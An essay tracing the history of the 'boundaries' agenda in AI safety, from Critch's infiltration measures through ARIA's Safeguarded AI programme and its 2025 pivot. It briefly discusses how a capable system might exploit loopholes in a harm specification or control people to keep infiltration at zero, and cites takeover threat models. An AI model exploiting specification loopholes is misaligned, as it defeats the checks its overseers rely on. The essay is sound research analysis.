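Zarncke's test differs from zero infiltration because it compares the next inner state with the next state of the environment, whereas Critch compares it with the present one. If a fresh coin toss in the environment overwrites a bit inside the agent at every step, infiltration is one full bit, but the agent passes Zarncke's test because the bit then matches the old toss and is independent of the new one. If one random event sets a bit inside and a bit outside during the same step, the agent fails his test but infiltration is zero, so a careful program would check both conditions.

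Zarncke tried his program on simulated agents, simple state machines that act as controllers in a shared environment. He reports no accuracy figures but describes the program's mistakes. Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one. The program put variables that rarely changed in the wrong category unless it had a great deal of data, so he altered the simulated machines to avoid the problem. It also counted agents that behaved identically as one. Separate solar panels that all responded to the sun in the same way, for example, passed the blanket test as a single agent.

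He came to think the solar panel result made sense, and it resembles functional decision theory, in which an agent identifies with every copy of its algorithm. But it would be a bad result for a safety specification, which has to protect each person separately. Merging agents that interact is a worse problem, because people share kitchens, money and air. A smaller ε makes the program merge more agents, and a larger one makes it treat more leakage as normal.

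Zarncke adds that a single overlooked variable that influences several others can hide the true boundaries, and that the computation grows combinatorially with the number of variables. He argues that some efficient method must exist, because people can recognise agents. He says that his method does not yet find agents in real-world data.

He also proposed several measures that he has not yet programmed. An internal variable would count as memory if its past value helped to predict the agent's next internal state, given everything else about the agent's present state. Another measure would estimate whether two agents are likely to cooperate:

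κ = b · p · ρ / c

Here b is the benefit to one agent per bit it learns about the other's action, c is the other's loss per bit it discloses, p is the chance that the first agent senses the cooperative act, and ρ is how much the two have in common. Zarncke expects cooperation when κ is greater than 1, but doesn't prove it. He draws an analogy with Hamilton's rule from biology, under which animals help relatives when the benefit, weighted by kinship, exceeds the helper's loss. If b is 4, p is 0.5, ρ is 0.6 and c is 1, κ is 1.2, so he would expect cooperation.

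The Foresight Institute lists the project under 2026 on its profile page for Gunnar Zarncke. The project's stated aims include tools that would let regulators detect agents without relying on what the designers say about them.

### A definition of goals

*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, a very short post from March 2026, came out of the research training programme MATS, under the mentorship of Richard Ngo. It starts by dividing the world into the agent, the external world and the dynamics that connect them, including observations and actions. A footnote cites Critch and a 2025 piece by Abram Demski for the mathematics of such divisions. The agent has a model of the world that includes herself. Her goals are the events in this model that are probable only because she will act to bring them about.

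Under this definition, if a woman expects to be at work by nine and would not get there without setting out, being at work is one of her goals. The definition also counts side effects as goals. She expects to burn petrol on the way, which is likely only because she will drive, but she is not aiming to burn it. The post contains no formulas, so it uses Critch's definition only as background.

### Definitions, proofs, conjectures and experiments

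| Kind | Result | Bearing on boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Critch's living system, with infiltration and exfiltration (2022) | Grades a proposed boundary, but somebody has to propose it |
| Definition | Dalrymple's test for whether an action pierces a boundary (2024) | Needs a model of how a person normally works |
| Definition | Interface, system and interaction, from Myers's theory (2024) | Takes the interface as given |
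| Definition | Goals for embedded agents (2026) | Takes the division of the world as given |
| Proved | A decision rule that is always exactly right implies zero infiltration (2022) | Direct, but follows almost at once from the definitions |
| Proved | Critch's argument from Payor's lemma (2023) | Works equally well for any other norm |
| Proved | The theorems of Baltieri and colleagues and Virgo and colleagues (2025) | Assume the line between agent and environment |
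| Conjecture | Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis (2022) | Boundaries are his main candidate for the features it needs |
| Conjecture | Critch's coordination conjecture (2022) | Direct |
| Experiment | Zarncke's simulated controllers (2025) | Direct, with a different blanket condition from Critch's |

The deepest proved results are about regulation. The only proved result about boundaries in Critch's sense is the small corollary from his October 2022 post.

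The coordination conjecture comes from the same post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where Critch guessed that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting each other's boundaries. He reasoned that groups agree more easily on preferences they can express in widely shared concepts, and he thought mutual information and causation were such concepts. His human example was the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, whose principles include respect for autonomy. He saw science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that had already had to learn how to treat individual people.

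None of the work described here proves the conjecture or states it precisely enough to prove. A precise statement would require defining a protocol, specifying which colonies are covered, and describing how their members change over time. The 2025 framework could supply part of this. One could give each of several agents its own good set and ask whether some set of joint states keeps all of them successful forever. Sometimes no such set exists. For example, if two thermostats share a room, and one is set to keep it between 19 and 21 °C and the other between 23 and 25 °C, they cannot both succeed under any protocol. Critch had in mind interactions that can benefit everyone, so a theorem would need a condition that excludes cases like this. It would also have to show that the members of a colony tend to find a set of joint states in which they all keep succeeding, which is harder than showing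 that one exists.

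## Boundaries in provable-safety programmes, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, David Dalrymple's plan for provably safe AI became a British government research programme called Safeguarded AI. A year earlier, he had said that his favourite target for such a system was defending the boundaries of sentient beings. The programme kept his separation of world model, specification and proof, but boundaries in Critch's sense appear in neither its original plan nor its 2026 revision.

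The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research it thinks would not otherwise happen. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the budget is £59 million. Lakin told readers of his boundaries newsletter that the programme was open for applications in the same week as the Berkeley workshop, whose main known funder gave about $30,000.

### "Harmed" in the original plan

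Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, proposed what he called a gatekeeper. An AI system would go into use only after a simple, trusted program had checked a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome was low enough. He divided the work into three technical areas:

| Technical area | Task |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | A language and software for writing world models and specifications, and for checking proofs |
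| Machine learning | AI systems that help to write the models, search for proofs and train controllers that meet the specifications |
| Applications | Demonstrations in fields such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials |

Several groups would write the safety specifications. Scientists and engineers would describe their own fields with the help of specially trained AI models, and people would review every change. Groups of stakeholders would discuss which risks are acceptable and decide whether to go ahead with each use.

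Dalrymple gave one example of a specification that protects people. In words, it is

Pr(someone comes to harm if the AI system acts, and the same person does not if it does nothing) < 1/10,000.

To check it, one would run the world model twice for each way the unknown facts might turn out, once with the AI system and once without. Suppose a model of an electricity grid covers a million equally likely winters. Without the AI system, blackouts hurt people in 5,000 of them. With it, blackouts hurt people in 200, but in 150 of those winters at least one victim would otherwise have been safe. The probability of hurting someone who would otherwise have been safe is therefore 1.5 in 10,000, so the system fails even though it prevents most of the harm.

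The specification therefore limits new victims rather than requiring the fewest victims overall. A rule against crossing boundaries works the same way, and Lakin had disliked the alternative of minimising net violations because it came close to utilitarianism. Because the system is compared with doing nothing, a mugging it merely failed to prevent also does not count against it.

But a rule that compares harm with what would have happened if the system did nothing doesn't protect anyone who would have come to some harm anyway. Similarly, in Dalrymple's test of January 2024, adding more concrete around an imprisoned person did not count as a violation. The comparison also protects people less as they come to depend on the system. If a city can no longer run its grid without the AI controller, "doing nothing" means a blackout that hurts many people, and the controller could then hurt any of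 them without breaking the rule.

Dalrymple left "harmed" undefined. His January test of whether an action pierces a person's boundary could have served as a definition, but he did not suggest this in the plan.

This is partly because he wanted the modelling language to be what he called a meta-ontology, a general way of describing things, and did not want the programme to fix in advance which kinds of things exist. Just before the Austin workshop he had considered building boundaries into an AI system's basic terms, but the plan leaves them out. The plan includes twelve early questions for mathematicians, seven of them from participants in a December 2023 workshop. The questions are about diagrams, uncertainty and ways of combining proofs, and none is about how to define harm to a person.

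Dalrymple did keep one of his earlier aims. He hoped systems with such guarantees would eventually defend humanity against rogue AI, which resembles the role he had once proposed for a "night watchman" that protects everyone's boundaries.

### *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described a whole family of such designs. The seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each design has three parts:

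- A **world model** takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because nobody may know which distribution is right.
- A **safety specification** takes the AI system's policy and the world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. This could be the probability that a car never hits anyone.
- A **verifier** calculates that number or proves a limit on it.

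A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 36% after a week. A specification that must protect a person at every moment therefore needs an extremely accurate model or very short plans.

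Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and level 6 of handwritten rules for comprehensive safety. A rule that protected every person's boundary would belong at level 6. They offer eight examples, most of them much narrower, including these:

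| Task | What the specification requires |
|---|---|
| Translating computer code | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security flaws |
| Driving a car | The car follows a partly ranked set of rules, with a smaller core set for a backup system |
| Helping in the home | The robot does its chores, adapts to the person's needs and does people no harm |
| Diagnosing illness | The system identifies the disease and recommends effective treatment |
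| Screening orders for DNA | The system rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison |
| Stabilising the climate | The climate stays stable and ecosystems stay healthy |

The household robot comes closest to what boundaries were for, but the example does not define harm. An appendix does, using utilities. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility d, which represents what one would normally expect. An action x harms someone if it leads to an outcome o, some other action x′ would have led to o′ instead, and

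u(o) < d and u(o) < u(o′).

Suppose the default is an ordinary evening at home, with a utility of 0.8. If a robot leaves the floor wet and a woman slips and breaks her wrist, the utility might be 0.3. The robot harmed her, because the utility would have been 0.8 if it had dried the floor. If the robot instead fails to bake a cake that would have raised the utility to 0.9, she has suffered no harm, because she is still at the default.

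This definition handles the case of a surgeon removing a tumour better than a simple rule against crossing boundaries. If the default utility for a patient with that illness is 0.4 and the operation raises hers to 0.9, the surgeon has not harmed her. But the definition also counts no harm if he operates against her will, unless the utilities reflect her refusal. Someone must supply those utilities and defaults for every situation, and Critch had turned to boundaries largely to avoid starting from preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex world model would be very hard.

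### Can one specify harm well enough?

Critics of provable safety often doubt that anyone can write down what "harm" means, a difficulty that Dalrymple and colleagues take seriously. People disagree about borderline cases, and a measurable substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary life may stop doing so once a capable system searches for plans that score well on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

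Minimising infiltration would be risky, because a system could keep it at zero by controlling people in a way that never varies.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what a system should do or optimise for, so the problem is not unique to theirs. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep trying to raise its safety score. They expect better AI to help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

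The comparison with other approaches is fair, but it does not make harm easier to define. Setting an achievable limit helps only in part, because a system will still look for the plan that best achieves its task among those that pass, and that plan may exploit a loophole. Help from AI seems the most promising of these answers, and has become more so as models have improved. An AI critic could plausibly have found the case of the jailer. However, finding such cases is easier than showing that none remain, and proving that a plan meets the specification cannot rule them out.

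### The same violation in two models

Evan Miyazono's open problem from the Berkeley workshop was how to recognise the same boundary violation in two scientific models. The problem arises because Dalrymple wanted to build world models by having experts in different fields write separate models that work together. For instance, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change electricity demand in a model of the grid.

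Take the biologists' and chemists' models of a cell. Let α be a function that sends each detailed state x in the chemists' model to the matching state in the biologists' simpler model. Let C be the set of states that count as violations for the chemists, and B the set that count for the biologists. The two definitions agree if

x is in C exactly when α(x) is in B.

A safety proof needs only half of this, that whenever x is in C, α(x) is in B. The biologists may then raise false alarms, but they never miss a violation. Their model must also be a "sound abstraction", as Dalrymple and colleagues call it, which roughly means that it allows every behaviour that the detailed model allows. If both conditions hold, a proof that a plan avoids B also shows that it avoids C.

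Sometimes no useful B exists. Suppose the biologists record only whether the membrane is intact or broken, and a poison can pass through without breaking it. The chemists can distinguish a healthy cell from a poisoned one, but α maps both to "intact". If the biologists count "intact" as a violation, they wrongly flag every healthy cell, and if they do not, they miss the poison. In general, the two definitions can agree only if α never maps a violation and a harmless state to the same state in the biologists' model. To fix this, the biologists would have to identify the missing variable and add it to their model.

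Critch's measure does not solve the problem, because infiltration can change when a model is simplified. Suppose a lamp is on all day or off all day, with equal probability. In a detailed model, the receptors in a person's eye already match the lamp, and the next state of her brain copies the receptors. Infiltration is zero, because the lamp gives no information about her brain's next state beyond what the receptors already give. In a simpler model without the receptors, her brain matches the lamp directly, so infiltration is one bit and ordinary seeing is treated as a complete breach. Simplifying can also hide a real breach, if the simpler model leaves out the part of the person that the breach affects.

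ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded theory projects has 22 entries, including David Jaz Myers's work on double categorical systems theory, from which the Berkeley group took its definitions of systems and interfaces. Fernando Rosas, who wrote about causal blankets in 2020, leads another project, on world models at several scales. None of the 22 titles mentions boundaries or harm, but such work could supply functions like α and ways to check them. Someone would still have to define the violation in at least one model.

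### What the application teams had to specify

In August 2024, ARIA's call for applications, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. Each team would write models and specifications by hand for problems in its own field, starting with simple ones and progressing to harder ones. The possible fields included railway signals, medical devices, water systems and robots that work around people. ARIA wanted problems that were hard because they had many interacting parts, and ruled out those whose main difficulty was unsolved science. A specification based on the boundaries of living things would have had difficulty meeting this requirement, because researchers had not agreed on how to define such a boundary.

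One of the funded teams, led by the start-up HASH, worked on supply chains for medicines. ARIA had asked in its call for specifications for such supply chains based on public health rather than profit. It reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and looked for ways to deliver more drugs on time. ARIA did not describe harm to people as a boundary violation in either the call or its account of the project. A late delivery can kill a patient without anything crossing her boundary; in Miyazono's terms, it takes her outside her viability regime.

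ARIA also paid social scientists to study who should decide what counts as safe. In October, its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) call on social questions offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. They could work on ways for groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, or on bargaining solutions for people whose goals conflict. Critch had also begun with bargaining, but he asked what protects each party if the talks fail, which is not among the open problems ARIA lists. The call cites a paper by Critch and David Krueger for its broad discussion of AI and society. Critch had hoped observers could find boundaries by measurement, but under ARIA's approach people would negotiate over what to protect.

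### The change of direction in 2025 and 2026

ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part of the programme. It had already paid several teams to prepare full proposals when it cancelled the competition in late 2025. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. He said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

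Dalrymple wanted to spend more on tools for writing and checking proofs, and to use them for software, hardware and systems of many AI agents as well as for machinery. He thought AI companies could also train their models with these tools. A model trained to pass a set of tests may find a trick that works only on those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. He wanted the tools to help people oversee AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own, too.

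Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Firewalls were among the examples of boundaries in Critch's first post. But engineers decide where a firewall goes and what may pass through it, so Dalrymple needed neither Critch's formulas nor a way to find the boundary of a living thing. The firewall would protect people only indirectly, by keeping attackers out of systems that people depend on.

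ARIA then cancelled the second and larger round of application projects, for which it had planned to spend more than £8 million, and turned to cybersecurity. The original aim had been to show a much safer way to release powerful AI than through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA explained that this aim assumed companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had proved the assumption wrong. In 2024 it had left verified software out of the applications call because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

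Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, replaced Dalrymple's founding document. She wrote that the world had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The work now has two areas, tools and applications, and is due to end in late 2027.

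Ammann keeps the idea of limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and she too leaves "harm" undefined. She uses "boundary" for the line between hardware and software and for divisions between organisations. She expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the proofs' specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check very carefully. She wants the specifications to come close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection.

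## Why the agenda stayed small

ARIA's programme could have been the best-funded user of the agenda's ideas, but it did not use boundaries. By then hardly anyone was working on them. There is no sign of another workshop after the one in Berkeley in April 2024, and the last grant clearly meant for boundaries work was made that June. The closest thing since then is Zarncke's project on finding agents in data.

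### Measures of size

The research firm Arb's annual surveys of technical AI safety are the best measure of the agenda. Both *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* have an entry for boundaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has no such entry among its theoretical or multi-agent agendas, or in its "graveyard" of inactive ones.

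| Survey | Full-time workers (estimate) | People named | Output | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | Lakin (full time), Critch, Dalrymple | Problem statements and plans for a workshop | A private donor and the Foresight Institute, under $100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | The same three, Miyazono and Baltieri | Lakin's posts | Unknown |
| 2025 | No entry | | | |

These figures are rough. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry in 2024. They found no critiques of boundaries, although Abram Demski had published one a year earlier, and they left out everything written at the Berkeley workshop. Lakin complained in a comment on the 2024 review that the boundaries entry linked to a very old post. The 2023 figure is probably more accurate, since Lakin also commented on that review.

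The agenda has no entry in the 2025 review partly because the reviewers changed how they sorted agendas. They grouped them more by type of solution and less by who led them, which disadvantaged an agenda identified mainly by the people in it. They also warn that leaving out a researcher or a paper is not strong evidence against its relevance.

Posts on the subject also became rarer. In 2025 the tag that Lakin maintained held twenty posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for research. Of the first fifteen listed, seven were about three years old, six were about two years old, and one was the much older *Embedded Agency*. The only recent one was by Jan Kulveit, about his own theory of agents made up of smaller agents. Lakin collected eleven of his own posts in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, and the newest is about two years old.

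Lakin seems to be the only person who ever worked on boundaries full time. AI safety as a whole grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which summarises estimates by Stephen McAleese.

Yet one person was a normal size for a theoretical agenda. The 2023 review lists one person working on the incentives of systems that make predictions, with $33,200, and two on formal definitions of disempowerment, with $60,300. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which is much better established, had three people in 2025. The low headcount is therefore easier to explain than why nobody continued the work when Lakin cut back. Other small groups kept going. Dovetail, which is run by Alex Altair and tries to formalise ideas such as agency, had two people and $60,000 in 2024, and was running a fellowship for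 newcomers by the next year. Its members in 2024 included a Dalcy K, apparently the same Dalcy who had planned and then withdrawn the experiment on boundaries in cellular automata.

### Where the participants went

Critch was already setting up a company, Encultured AI, when he wrote his first posts on boundaries. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), he says it took him most of 2012 to 2021 to realise that he should be building businesses. By 2024 his business was in health technology. It collects patients' medical records, uses AI to research their questions and helps them prepare for appointments.

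He put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to loss of control over one of the first artificial general intelligence systems, a danger he thought was no longer neglected. The other 50 came from what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which businesses gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and humanity then dies of pollution, shortages or war. He chose health care because he wanted to prevent this by strengthening industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers. He still spent a day or a day and a half each week on controlling AI.

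Critch gives no reason for leaving the mathematics of boundaries, but he had not dropped the idea of boundaries. He wrote that the concept of health is attractive partly because it is meaningful at every scale from cells to civilisations, and because healthy things at each scale share certain features, including "flexible but functional boundaries".

But Critch's theory does not cover well the danger he now feared most. That danger closely resembles the economic takeover that a reader had put to Lakin as a counterexample, in which the AI system crosses nobody's boundary. Critch even expected between 1% and 10% of people to go along with the process willingly. His older work on bargaining fits this danger better. When a reader asked how people could keep favourable regulations without any power to enforce them, he answered that, almost by definition, they had to keep some economic or political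 power. In the language of his first post, they need a fallback. Critch does not make this connection himself, and any claim that it influenced his choice of work would be a guess.

In an undated comment, Lakin says that he found AI safety work outside a leading AI company very hard to justify financially, "so I stopped". He also found it hard to believe that the work was so important when it often did not pay.

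Lakin returned to psychology, a subject he had stayed interested in. In *How I turned doing therapy into object-level AI safety research*, written a month before the Berkeley workshop, he says he came to boundaries from psychology and found that his intuitions about the separation between people seemed to apply between people and AI systems as well. His later posts are mostly about therapy, social anxiety and personal breakthroughs that do not last. He reports that Softmax, an AI company, has funded his research, but does not say what the research was about. On his profile page, he says he now spends most of his time with company founders and on research, for the sake of "greater collective intelligence".

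Garrabrant and Demski continued to work on theory, but neither had ever made boundaries his main project. The 2025 review lists a paper by Garrabrant and others on causality between levels of abstraction, and work by Demski on trust and on how a system that rewrites itself could keep its goals.

### Money and organisation

Money is the only reason a participant has given for his own departure. It explains much of why the agenda stayed small, because Lakin had created the tag, compiled the literature, written the newsletter, raised the grants and co-organised the workshops. The survey figures of 1 and then 0.5 are probably just estimates of his working hours.

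Funding does not explain why no one replaced Lakin. The best-known contributors had other income, and Dalrymple had a government programme. After Berkeley, Miyazono was looking for ways to fund work on the open problems and asked anyone who wanted to do it to email him. A larger grant in 2024 might have kept Lakin at work for another year or two, but it would have made little difference to the others.

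Miyazono said another workshop was hard to arrange because the category theorists and the artificial-life researchers went to different conferences. This is a weak explanation for why the whole agenda stayed small, because people from the two groups did work together on the 2025 theorems about regulation. They had found a problem they shared, though it was different from the agenda's.

### Definitions and aims

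Participants at Berkeley reported that their disagreement over the word "system" was an obstacle. The lack of agreed definitions may not explain why the agenda stayed small, though, since researchers often work for years on things they cannot define. The 2024 review says that existing theories of optimisation are either rigorous or good at capturing what people mean by the word, but not both, and it still counts between one and ten people working on the topic. Corrigibility has no agreed definition either, and the 2025 review lists about twenty publications on it.

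The boundaries group had several purposes, whereas corrigibility has an agreed one, which is to build a system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Within the group, Critch wanted a foundation for bargaining, Dalrymple wanted a safety specification, and Garrabrant wanted a general way to divide up the world. Lakin and Dalrymple discussed these differences in their dialogue but did not offer them as a reason for the agenda's size.

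Still, the inference seems sound given what people did next. Each could pursue their own purpose without the others, and usually without a definition of a boundary. Dalrymple built tools for writing specifications and let their users decide what to specify. Garrabrant could keep studying abstraction in general. A better definition might have held the group together for a while, but only if it served all of these purposes better.

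Demski has described something similar on a larger scale. In a passage quoted by Arb Research, he says that over a decade of work on AI safety he had watched research partnerships begin with a common project and slowly drift apart over matters of taste. This changed for him in the spring of 2025, after a conversation with Garrabrant about a talk he had been giving for a year, and his circle seemed to arrive at "a shared space". The work from that period was about trust and concepts. The boundaries agenda may have belonged to the earlier years, when collaborators were drifting apart.

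### Experiments and language models

A newcomer to boundaries research in 2023 had no obvious project to take up, because there was no data set, no program to improve and no score to beat. Neither Lakin's call for empirical projects nor Dalcy's plan for a test bed supplied any of these. Zarncke's program came three years after Critch's definition and had no accuracy figures for others to improve on.

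ChatGPT came out four months after Critch's first post, and after that there were plenty of experiments to do in other areas of AI safety. The 2025 review estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models by training on their outputs, and more than 100 on testing what models can do. Anyone with a laptop and some programming experience could start such a project within a week. This must have drawn away many people who might otherwise have taken an interest in theory, though none of the main participants says it drew him away.

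In 2024 Critch gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before the end of 2029. Someone with that forecast could reasonably doubt that a theory without a settled definition would be ready in time. Critch instead concluded that he should work on what would go wrong after it arrived.

The shift to language models only partly explains why the agenda stayed small, since it applies to every theoretical agenda, including the ones that survived. The boundaries group could also have studied the new models. For example, a language model may run as thousands of copies that share their weights but see different conversations, and whether these are one agent or thousands is a question about boundaries. Kulveit took up the individuality of AI systems in 2025 in *The Pando Problem*. Critch's group had mostly thought about how to protect people and had less to say about where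 an AI system ends.

### Was the idea absorbed elsewhere?

The agenda arguably survived by merging into something larger. The 2025 review lists both Critch and Lakin under a new heading, "Aligning what?", which covers attempts to align things above and below the level of a single AI system, such as institutions, cultures, markets and the separate drives inside one system. Critch's contribution is about collective intelligence and morality, and Lakin's is titled *Alignment first, intelligence later*. The same heading includes Kulveit and Richard Ngo, who supervised the 2026 post on goals that cites Critch. All of them are interested in agents that contain other agents, which was a large part of the original appeal of boundaries.

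The people and the theme moved elsewhere, but the mathematics did not. If others had absorbed Critch's definition, someone would probably have measured infiltration, proved things about it, or replaced it with an improved version. Instead, the post on goals and Zarncke's paper cite the definition in passing. The view that the idea was absorbed is an inference from how the reviewers sorted their entries. Critch's remark about healthy boundaries is the closest any participant comes to saying so.

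### The comparison with agent foundations

Research on boundaries is part of agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that looks for mathematical theories of agents in general. In June 2026, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* criticised the whole branch. The post compares it to the work of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who expressed his theory of the self in symbols and equations that looked exact but predicted very little. Its author thinks that researchers in agent foundations often leave their assumptions unstated and build theories on other theories, producing "castles in the sky". He adds that informal ideas and rigorous results are hard to tell apart on LessWrong, which publishes both.

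Several readers defended the field. One replied that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist, and that trying for decades to invent a flashlight that sees through walls is better than mapping everything under the street lamps. Another complained that the post criticises the field both for having too little rigour and for being too interested in rigour.

Critch writes out his conditions and formulas and says which choices he is leaving open, but he leaves too many of them open. Hardly anyone built on his work.

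A reader who had once given a talk on the field in Tokyo made a more damaging comment. He said that its programmes run fairly independently and have no good way to build on each other's progress. He also asked why nobody was testing the theories on real models, such as by checking whether ChatGPT uses functional decision theory internally. The first complaint applies to the boundaries agenda, since neither the 2025 theorems about regulation nor Zarncke's program used Critch's formulas.

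*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* observes that people in this field give up on a task after failing at it, without proving it impossible. That is roughly what happened with boundaries. Eisenstat's grasshopper example ruled out one way of searching for them, but no one has shown that a good definition cannot exist, and no one announced that the work was over.

### Mathematicians or problems

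In 2022, a shortage of mathematicians was a reasonable explanation for the agenda's small size. Critch had left conjectures unproved, and few people were qualified to help. AI systems now prove research-level theorems, often with proofs that a computer can check, so anyone who can state a problem exactly can cheaply get a serious attempt at it. If labour had been the main constraint, results about boundaries would probably have started to appear by now.

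The Berkeley workshop had already cast doubt on this explanation. A room full of mathematicians worked on the agenda for four days and spent much of the time deciding what the question was. *Agent foundations*, a 2025 post by Altair subtitled "not really math, not really science", helps explain why. Mathematicians can start from any axioms, whether or not they describe anything real, and scientists have observations to explain. Someone trying to define a boundary has neither fixed axioms nor agreed observations.

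Handing a problem to an AI system too soon can produce a correct theorem that misses the point. Suppose researchers ask the system to find every way of splitting a world into viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment so that infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. In a world of 100 bits where a fair coin resets every bit at every step, any split that puts 25 bits in each part meets this condition, because the present state doesn't help to predict the next one. Every such split therefore counts as a perfect boundary, even though nothing in that world is alive and in need of protection.

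A definition that requires a system to persist still includes stones, and if it also requires the system to act, someone has to decide which actions count. At each step a person has to judge whether the definition covers the right things, and a proof cannot settle that. AI systems can help by suggesting definitions and looking for counterexamples, but people would still have to specify what the definition should cover.

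A set of worked cases would supply this. Each would pair a toy world that has exact transition probabilities with a verdict that people had agreed on beforehand. The verdicts would be that the bullet and the jailer's steady control are violations, the wanted surgery is not, and the dead cell no longer counts as a living system. A definition would succeed if it gave the right verdict in every case, including some that its inventor had not seen. The cases would also give newcomers the benchmark they lacked. Dalrymple's answers to seven test cases in January 2024 are the closest thing to such a set, but he gave them in words, mostly with a "probably", for situations that nobody had modelled.
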